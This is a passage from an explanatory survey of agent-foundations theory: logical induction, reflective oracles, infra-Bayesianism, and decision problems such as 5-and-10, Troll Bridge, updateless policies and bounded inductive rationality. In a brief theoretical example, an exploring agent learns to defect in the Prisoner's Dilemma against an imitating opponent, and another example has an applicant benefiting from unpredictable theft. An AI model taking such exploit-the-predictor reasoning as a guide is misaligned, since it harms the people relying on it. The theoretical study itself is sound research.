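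Traders could also connect mathematics with observations, since Garrabrant and colleagues allow the same market to price both.

For example, suppose a box prints "even" or "odd" on day n according to the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi. As proofs about the early digits arrive, a trader can see that those digits match the box's old printouts. It buys "the digit is even" and sells "the box prints even" whenever the first costs less, and does the opposite whenever the first costs more. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, a new printout moves the price of the claim about pi close to $0 or $1, long before a proof could. If the proof comes before the printout, the same trader helps predict what the box will print.

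Partial patterns also help with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an inductor predicts the moves of an opponent that can compute the inductor's exact prices and always plays the cheapest move. If rock costs 20 cents and the other moves cost 40 cents each, the opponent plays rock. A trader can profit by buying every move that costs clearly less than a third of a dollar. All three prices must therefore approach 1/3, as in the Nash equilibrium, although no trader has a model of the opponent. Tiny price differences still determine the opponent's moves, which the inductor never learns to predict.

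### Computing time, trusted inputs and the inductor's self

The known inductor can handle a cleverer opponent, but it uses far more computing power than any of its traders, and the patterns it is guaranteed to learn are ones that much smaller programs could detect. In this respect it is more like Alexei, who is bigger than his video game, than like Emmy. Limiting the traders to linear time would reduce the computing power the inductor needs, but the inductor would still need more than any of them.

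In the theorems, a day is one step of the algorithm, however many seconds that step takes. A camera may deliver 30 frames a second, while the known algorithm could need longer than the age of the universe to set one day's prices. Someone would have to store the frames until the inductor could process them, and by then its forecasts would be about the distant past.

An inductor also depends on its deductive process to release only true sentences. A designer can make this more plausible by having the process release "the camera sent a 1" instead of "the cloth is green", so that the inductor can doubt the camera. But suppose a hardware fault causes the process to release both "the fifth bit is a 1" and "the fifth bit is not a 1". No world makes both true, so no allowed worlds remain. Traders' possible gains then stop growing, because the definition counts gains only in allowed worlds. Any computable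 prices would satisfy the criterion from that day on, even nonsensical ones, so the inductor would lose all its guarantees.

The inductor's self-knowledge is limited too. It covers the prices its algorithm defines, but not the physical machine that computes them, which a cosmic ray might corrupt. The inductor can learn from a camera whether the figures on the machine's screen match the defined prices, just as it can learn whether the box's printouts match the digits of pi. But if the hardware fails, the agent acts on the machine's numbers, even if they differ from those prices.

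### Can either theory do without a boundary?

Jeffrey denied that there is a sharp line between what a person observes and what they infer. In Demski's dialogue, the defender of conditioning wants to keep that line because it makes a machine easier to design. Engineers can run each computation several times at a lower level to catch hardware errors, so that the main program can treat its inputs as certain. The Jeffrey character replies that this checking is also part of the reasoning. A more flexible machine could attach a degree of confidence to each result and repeat a computation only when more confidence was worth the extra time.

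He also suggests that a teacher could give a machine virtual evidence about an abstract question, such as how to approach a problem, without first describing the lesson as an observation.

Each time a defender of conditioning moves the evidence further inwards, from the cloth towards the bits the program received, the agent has to model another channel, which can fail in its own ways. This makes the model bigger, and realizability requires all of it to be right.

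Neither theory removes the boundary entirely. A Jeffrey update needs a new probability for some proposition, and virtual evidence needs a likelihood ratio. Something outside the rule, such as an eye, a camera or a teacher, has to supply that number. Demski likes the idea of abolishing the boundary but has not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it. Logical induction puts the boundary at the deductive process. Jeffrey's theory is better suited to unreliable inputs, while logical induction explains more of what happens after an input arrives.

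### Filtered evidence

The boundary matters most when the inputs are claims that somebody has chosen to make. If a car seller truthfully reports only the tests a car has passed, a buyer who conditions on those results alone will overrate the car. The standard Bayesian advice is to condition on the fact that the seller reported these results and not others. Demski has shown that no computable reasoner can follow this advice in every case.

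He considers a listener who hears a series of claims and would like to have four properties:

- The listener gives some probability to the speaker eventually making all the claims in any set that a program can list.
- The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so the probability of X, given that the speaker claims X, is 1.
- The probabilities of X and not-X never add up to more than 1.
- An algorithm can compute the listener's probabilities.

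The third property requires so little logic that the listener can be unsure of any theorem. Yet no listener who updates by conditioning can have all four properties.

To see why, suppose the speaker is a simple program that lists the theorems of PA one by one. By the first property, the listener gives this possibility some probability at the start. As the claims keep matching it, its probability rises and at some point passes 0.6. The listener is then at least 60% sure that the speaker will eventually claim any given theorem, however long its proof. Because the listener trusts the speaker, it must give every theorem a probability of at least 0.6 straight away. By the third property, it must give every sentence that PA refutes a probability of at most 0.4. An algorithm could then separate theorems from refuted sentences by comparing their probabilities with 1/2, but no algorithm can separate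 them.

The speaker in this argument doesn't have to be cleverer than the listener, who may be able to predict each claim just before hearing it. But a full explanation of why the speaker made one claim may involve everything the speaker will ever say, and the listener can't work all of that out in advance.

A listener can consider fewer kinds of speaker to avoid being trolled, as in Eisenstat's untrollable prior, but then it can't learn how a real speaker chooses what to say.

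Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that anyone is perfectly honest, or that any observation is perfectly reliable. Demski finds this unappealing but has no strong argument against it. The doubt would have to be much larger for some theorems than for others. With a small, fixed doubt, where the listener gives each claim a probability of 0.99 once the speaker has made it, every theorem still gets at least 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. And if the listener gives perfect honesty any positive probability, the same argument applies to its beliefs conditional on honesty.

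Demski prefers to drop the requirement that each hypothesis have consequences for everything at once. A logical inductor can be confident that the speaker will keep listing theorems, yet price one particular theorem at 10 cents until a trader connects the two. Meanwhile, its prices are incoherent, because it trusts the speaker and expects the speaker to claim the theorem. Traders correct such inconsistencies gradually, and infinitely many remain on any given day.

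### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different solution, the reflective oracle, in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about weaker machines but not about machines that use the oracle itself, so ordinary oracles form a hierarchy. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about the machines that use it. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

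Letting the oracle answer some queries at random removes the paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. In rock-paper-scissors, players who use the oracle to predict each other end up choosing each move with probability 1/3.

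Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs with access to the oracle. The agent is a program of this kind, so its prior can include worlds that contain it and others like it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this version excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main criticism is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

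No program can compute a reflective oracle, for the same reason that no listener can have all four of Demski's properties. A program can search for a proof or refutation of a sentence and output 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. The oracle's answers about such programs would separate theorems from refuted sentences, which no program can do. However, an algorithm can approximate at least one reflective oracle, with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. An algorithm can therefore also approximate the reflective version of AIXI, giving its current best guess whenever it is stopped.

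The oracle also removes logical uncertainty. An agent can use it to learn the 87,653rd digit of pi without calculating it. Demski and Garrabrant therefore list logical omniscience among the main limitations of agents built this way. Reflective oracles are a model of how equally powerful reasoners could have accurate beliefs about each other, but the model applies only to reasoners that never have to wait for a computation.

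Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a reflective universal inductor, which predicts an agent's own actions along with everything the agent perceives. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent and any other agents. The hypotheses cover all computable universes, and simpler ones get more weight. Since the true universe is among them, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and the future doesn't resemble the past.

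The agent prefers simple hypotheses, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. The agent therefore starts out expecting other agents to resemble it, and treats its own behaviour as evidence about theirs.

### Predicting one's own actions without an oracle

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's prior, without a reflective oracle, to predict its actions and perceptions as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses don't include the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask how well it would predict if an adversary chose the actions.

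In a simple test world, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. For some sequences of actions, the prior never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls towards zero, even though it is given each action before predicting the reward. AIXI's usual prior takes the actions as given and predicts only the rewards, and its probability for the same series never falls below some fixed positive number.

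This doesn't contradict the bound on prediction loss, which compares the prior with hypotheses about the whole sequence. The claim that the reward matches the action leaves the actions open, so it isn't one of those hypotheses. A logical inductor learns the claim because a trader can bet on it every day, whatever the actions are.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair. Because Solomonoff's prior allows for the sequence stopping, its probabilities for the next bit need not add up to 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictions converge to the right answer in any deterministic world of the kind AIXI considers, even against an adversary. So the original prior does eventually assign little probability to the wrong reward, but it repeatedly assigns too much to the sequence being about to end. Whether rescaling also works in worlds with an element of chance is an open problem.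 The agent may also never choose the troublesome actions.

Wyeth and Hutter are less convinced by a more extreme proposal from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. To them, the proposal seems to include every problem of embeddedness while assuming too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the universe, a viewpoint no embedded agent can take.

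### Incomplete models and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy represents a partial hypothesis as an incomplete model, which is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, "the reward matches the action" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which that claim is certain, however the actions are chosen. In 2017 Kosoy described a forecaster that starts with a list of incomplete models. If the true distribution belongs to one of them, the forecasts come to agree with that model. The proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecasts, much like the traders in a logical inductor.

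This requires less than realizability, because the agent needs only a true statement about the world, not a complete description. But the theorem guarantees nothing about matters that the statement leaves open. For example, a model that contains every distribution is always correct but makes no predictions, because it rules nothing out.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends the idea to agents that act. Such an agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result across them. If the set allows a rock-paper-scissors opponent to play in any way, the best plan is to choose each move with probability 1/3. This plan breaks even on average against every opponent, so the agent doesn't need to model how the opponent thinks.

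Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is also an attempt to remove the fixed boundary around the agent. Its hypotheses concern both the state of the physical world and the results of computations, and they determine which computations the world is running. An agent can then look for itself by checking where, if anywhere, the world runs its program. Logical inductors have no comparable account of how their mathematical definition relates to the physical computer running them.

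The approaches differ in what they assume, what they guarantee in the long run and what they need to compute:

| | Assumption | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | The deductive process releases only true sentences | No efficient trader exploits the prices | Computable, but far slower than its traders |
| Reflective universal inductor | The true universe is among those it considers | Predictions converge to the true probabilities | Requires an oracle that no program can compute |
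| Rescaled universal prior over actions and perceptions | A deterministic, computable rule produces the perceptions, whatever the actions | Predictions of the perceptions converge to the truth | Not computable |
| Incomplete models | The true distribution belongs to at least one listed set | Forecasts come to agree with that set | The general theorem sets no limit on running time |

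## Making decisions with a logical inductor

To choose between actions, an agent has to judge what each one would lead to. For Emmy, the embedded agent, her own choice is one more fact about the world, and she may be able to predict it before she acts. If she does, she has to judge what would follow from actions she knows she won't take. Two ideas that might help are a theory of what would follow if a logical fact were different, and choosing a whole policy instead of a single action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explored both, but logical induction, published the next year, doesn't provide either one.

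### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't work out the value of taking the $10 by conditioning on that action, because that would mean dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that relies on proofs instead. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, an agent that searches long enough always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

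The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose φ is provable. The agent's search then succeeds, so it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true.
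4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic is sound and φ is true, but the second half of φ is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it provides no useful information about what the agent would have received by taking it. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent would only confirm the proof.

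A search of limited length needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and Levine lists the length those proofs may need as an open problem. Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. The program FairBot cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. A proof that two FairBots both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists and that they do cooperate. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in the proof language Lean.

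Some simple repairs to the 5-and-10 agent don't solve the problem in general. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here because its world is so simple. In a more complicated world, the informative proofs get longer while the misleading ones barely do, so the agent may find a misleading one first. Giving the agent some doubt about its hardware isn't enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path, and could take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly only because it imagines taking that path with damaged circuits.

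A better repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. If PA is consistent, the agent can never prove that it will leave the $10 behind, so the argument above fails.

### Expectations conditional on an action

An agent with a logical inductor can choose between the $5 and the $10 without proofs. Each day it can take whichever action has the higher expected payment according to the inductor. Garrabrant showed in 2017 that this agent may also take the $5 forever.

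Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that the agent will get $5 if the agent takes the $5, and almost nothing if the agent takes the $10. Each bet is void if the agent takes the other bill. The trader has enough money to set the agent's expected payoff for both choices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader can make money by betting against the second bet, because it never pays out.

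The inductor's prices can be almost perfect while this happens. Suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs a millionth of a dollar, and "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs a tenth of that. Both claims are false, so their true value is $0 and both prices are within a millionth of a dollar of it. But dividing the second price by the first gives a 10% chance that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10. If it expects nothing in the other 90% of cases, its expected payment from taking the $10 is about $1. As the probability of an action tends to zero, tiny errors in price can produce any conditional expectation.

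The theorem about conditioning a logical inductor doesn't rule this out. It covers only conditions consistent with PA, and PA can refute "the agent takes the $10 today" whenever the agent doesn't take it.

If an inductor's prices were always consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and it priced every proved sentence at exactly $1, it would get this problem right, because the agent can prove what each bill is worth. The difficulty remains when the agent must learn from experience what its actions lead to, which is the usual reason for wanting an inductor.

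### Exploration and its costs

The void bets are harmless to the rich trader only because the agent never takes the $10. Garrabrant therefore considered an agent that takes an action, regardless of its expectations, whenever the inductor gives that action a probability below some small number, such as 1%. As with the paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own prices, the inductor can't predict on which days this will happen. A trader that undervalues the $10 now loses money, and the agent comes to take the $10 on about 99% of days.

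The unpredictability matters because, according to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that knew when it was about to explore could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the other days.

Exploring 1% of the time costs this agent about 5 cents per choice. It would do far more harm if one of the actions were driving off a cliff. A less obvious problem is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing may benefit the applicant if it is a rare, random act that the interviewer couldn't foresee, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who stole habitually.

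In an example from Garrabrant, restated here in dollars, an agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill each day. It also gets a bonus of $100 multiplied by the probability that its inductor gave that day to its taking the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days gets about $104 on a typical day, while one that takes the $10 on 99% of days gets about $11. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so on the days it explores, the bonus is the same whichever bill it takes. The agent therefore learns from exploring that taking the $10 is worth $5 more, and it ends up with about $11 a day.

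The same thing happens when such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally capable opponent that tries to imitate it. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent can't foresee random defections, so the agent gains from them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, a problem Demski presents using results by Sam Eisenstat, the chicken rule and exploration themselves cause the trouble. An agent can cross a bridge for a reward of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent's reward is −10.

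The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If it assigns probability 0 to an action, it takes that action, which is a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and does not cross if the expectations are equal. The troll treats the chicken rule as a bad reason to cross. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

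1. Suppose φ is provable. The agent is then certain of φ, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Crossing didn't look better than staying, so the agent must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
3. The troll counts this as a bad reason and blows up the bridge, so the agent gets −10.
4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ.

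The agent is therefore certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it never crosses. It would still refuse if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing gained it 10, because it gives a safe crossing no probability. An agent that explores at random does no better if the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross.

Demski says the argument also applies to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the bridge every day. The agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 points each day, before it finds the proof and stops. Step 1 still works in a market because traders push up the price of φ once it is proved.

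*Passing Troll Bridge* is more cautious. It concludes that an agent using a variant of logical induction whose prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears probably refuses to cross. It also identifies a loophole in the original version, again based on Löb's theorem, that appears to allow the same failure. The loophole might also bring back the misleading proofs of the 5-and-10 problem.

Demski's readers disagreed about whether the agent is making a mistake. One defended the agent by arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the agent is right to expect an explosion if it crosses. Demski accepts that an agent that relies only on proofs has reason not to cross. But an agent with probabilities should be able to judge that its logic is very likely consistent and risk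 crossing.

The disputed premise is that an agent should evaluate an action by adding "I do this" to what it knows and seeing what follows, as if it had observed itself acting. Someone watching this agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but the reasoning is circular when the agent uses it to choose. The agent concludes that crossing is bad because it would cross only for a bad reason, and it would need a bad reason only because it has concluded that crossing is bad. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen leads to checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only weak players give up their queen, and a weak player would bungle the rest. His objection seems right, especially for the agent that has already crossed safely many times.

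Loosening the connection between proofs and beliefs can block the argument. For example, limiting how much traders can bet keeps a proof from immediately settling a price. Demski finds this unsatisfying because tightening the connection would make the agent's decisions much worse in this case, even though it improves the agent's beliefs by every other standard.

### What if a theorem were false?

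If the agent's program guarantees that it takes the $5, the question "What would I get if I took the $10?" is about an impossible situation. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from something impossible a counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical induction doesn't provide good answers to such questions.

In the early 1990s, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve (a certain kind of cubic equation) that was not modular. Modular curves have a symmetry that many mathematicians expected all elliptic curves to have. The answer is still sensible now that the theorem has been proved. A logical inductor could learn this connection before the proof appeared. Afterwards, the price of "the theorem is false" tends to zero, and the conditional price of any consequence is again one tiny number divided by another.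 Bets on what would follow if the theorem were false are void, so traders have no reason to keep that conditional price sensible.

The standard logic of "if it had been the case" sentences doesn't help either. In the theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible (a sentence of this kind whose "if" part is impossible) is true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the problem with Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false.

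Huang and Wen add two kinds of impossible worlds to the theory. Some break the laws of metaphysics but obey classical logic, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. People can reason normally about these worlds and may conclude that gold would still be a metal. In the others, logic can fail, and a sentence and its negation can both be true. A function selects the worlds relevant to each conditional, and the conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. In the stronger of their two systems, the function must select at least one world, so that a counterpossible (a conditional whose "if" part is impossible) can be false.

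This allows both verdicts about Hobbes, but the theory takes the selection function as given, so an agent would still need to know which impossible worlds to consult. A logical inductor also uses worlds that contradict arithmetic, but it discards them as proofs arrive. Once a proof rules out a false mathematical claim, a question about what would happen if the claim were true becomes a counterpossible for the inductor.

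### Choosing what to think about

A decision usually depends on a few facts, and an agent with limited time should concentrate on those. The known logical induction algorithm can't do this. For example, someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it focus on sentences that might help settle the conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate the computing time, consulting a partly trained inductor about which facts are related to the question. They describe the idea as purely speculative.

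*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent decides whether to examine an option in more detail. The agent starts with a coarse option, such as "split the resource", and may discover distinct ways to carry it out, such as giving the baker the rind or the fruit. It doesn't know beforehand what it will find. The model assumes a reflection principle that relates the agent's present valuation to the valuations it expects after thinking.

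For example, suppose an option seems to be worth $6, and the agent expects to find two ways of carrying it out, one worth $4 and the other $8. The average is still $6, so the agent doesn't expect its estimate of the option to change. But it will be able to pick the better version, so the thinking is worth up to $2. A logical inductor meets a similar reflection condition in the long run, so in principle an agent could use its expectations to estimate the value of further thinking. Computing those expectations would take far more computation than most decisions justify.

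### Keeping to an earlier policy

Learning something can also make an agent worse off. In an example by Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents.

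Before drawing, Alice would therefore choose to hide every card, but once she sees a low one she is tempted to show it. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. A Bayesian agent can do this by returning to its prior and choosing the best policy for every possible observation. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, because its prices change from day to day without conditioning.

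Garrabrant illustrates the problem with a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent sees but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent chooses a $5 or $10 bill to keep. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which earns $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But an agent that sees the bit before choosing has no reason to take the $5, because there is no bonus when the bit is 0 and its choice doesn't affect the bonus when the bit is 1. It learns to always take the $10 and earns about $10 each time.

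The conflict is sharper when the new information is a logical fact. In counterlogical mugging, a reliable stranger tells you that it made a decision before it knew whether the trillionth digit of pi was even or odd. It would ask you for $10 if the digit was even, and pay you $100 if the digit was odd and you would have paid had it been even. The digit turns out to be even. Before anyone computed it, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, but now you know that the world in which you would have won is impossible.

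*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* favours paying, but not in every such case. If the stranger had asked about the parity of 206,892,346, you could see at once that the number is even, and paying would be silly. The paper proposes letting an agent's earlier self answer questions that arise later, with thinking time proportional to the length of the question. That is enough time to read off the last digit of a number but not to compute a distant digit of pi. One reader objected that computing time is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether you trust the stranger not to have computed the digit before making the offer.

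Standard logical inductors can't be used to answer later questions from an earlier point of view in this way. On a given day they price only a limited list of sentences, and they must find those prices together. The post sketches an inductor arranged like an infinite hotel, with sentences of length n on the nth floor. A trader's order for a sentence may depend only on prices on the same floor or lower ones, from the same day or earlier. Traders carry their unspent money up from floor to floor. Finding the price of any sentence then takes only finitely many finite searches, and each trader's budget can be checked one floor at a time. The author reports getting lost in further technical difficulties and invites others to continue.

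### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) evaluate an agent's choices without defining rewards for the options it doesn't choose. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, announces an estimate of the reward for its choice and then receives the reward. They judge the agent against a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The set might contain every hypothesis computable within a certain time.

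A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In these tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

The agent may reject an attractive promise forever only if it has good evidence that following the hypothesis earns less than promised. In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $10. Every test of it pays the full $10, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least $10. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must take the $10 almost every time. No rich trader can prevent this, because the agent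 has to try the $10 before dismissing it.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction among hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Hypotheses start with no money but receive a small allowance every round. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

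A hypothesis that overestimates rewards loses money until it can no longer win. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity so that it keeps getting chances, but the average amount handed out per round must shrink to zero. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation also shrinks to zero.

One workable allowance gives the ith hypothesis 1/(n × i²) in round n, starting after round i. After a million rounds, the average overestimation is below 0.00003. But if other bidders keep the estimate at 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs about 5 × 10²² rounds to accumulate enough to outbid them. Replacing n with its square root cuts this to about 800 rounds but raises the bound on average overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.003. Both allowances satisfy the criterion because, like the logical induction criterion, it constrains only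 the long run.

The auction takes far less computation than the known logical inductor. If the hypotheses take up to g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent can't run in the same time as the hypotheses. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward. That hypothesis would outbid the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent would never test it.

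### What such an agent learns

If an efficient rule can pick out an option whose reward is always at least some known amount, a BRIA earns at least that much on average in the long run. A similar result covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. Suppose that at each step t it chooses between a fixed reward and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to choose the fixed reward when that is above 1/2 and the digit when the fixed reward is below 1/2.

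The theory also handles choices whose rewards depend on what the agent's own program chooses. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picked the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, the other would have been better. A BRIA learns to choose the first option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right.

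In many theories of learning, an agent instead tries to minimize regret, the gap between its reward and what another option would have given it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lower the agent's reward. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to choose option A. An agent that always chooses A earns 3/4 but has regret, because option B would have given it 1. An agent that always chooses B earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because A would also have given it 1/4. An agent that minimizes regret would therefore choose B and earn 1/2 less than if it always chose A.

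In games, two BRIAs can provably settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee by always making its safest move. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. In the long run, neither earns less than its guaranteed amount.

The result shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely. In the proof, the two players coordinate their random choices. When one tests a hypothesis such as "defect and earn more", the other makes the move that most lowers the first player's payoff, so the hypothesis fails. Two agents running separate auctions would have no obvious reason to time their moves this way. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether BRIAs' play converges to the equilibria of game theory.

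The criterion works well on the version of Troll Bridge in which the troll blows up the bridge only when PA is inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, crossing always earns the reward promised by a hypothesis that recommends it, so the agent learns to cross, and no proof can override that record. The auction would still fail against a troll that also blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed as a test, because every choice in the auction is a test of the winning bidder.

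The hidden bit still prevents a BRIA from keeping to the best policy, which earns $57.50 on average. If a BRIA followed that policy, a hypothesis that always recommended the $10 could accurately promise $10 when the bit is 0 and nearly $110 when it is 1. The agent would then have to raise its estimates to an average of almost $60, which is more than it earns and so violates the criterion.

A BRIA also doesn't have to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build BRIAs, but they don't want a theory of rationality to require random choices. They ask whether a modified criterion could also make an agent's beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.
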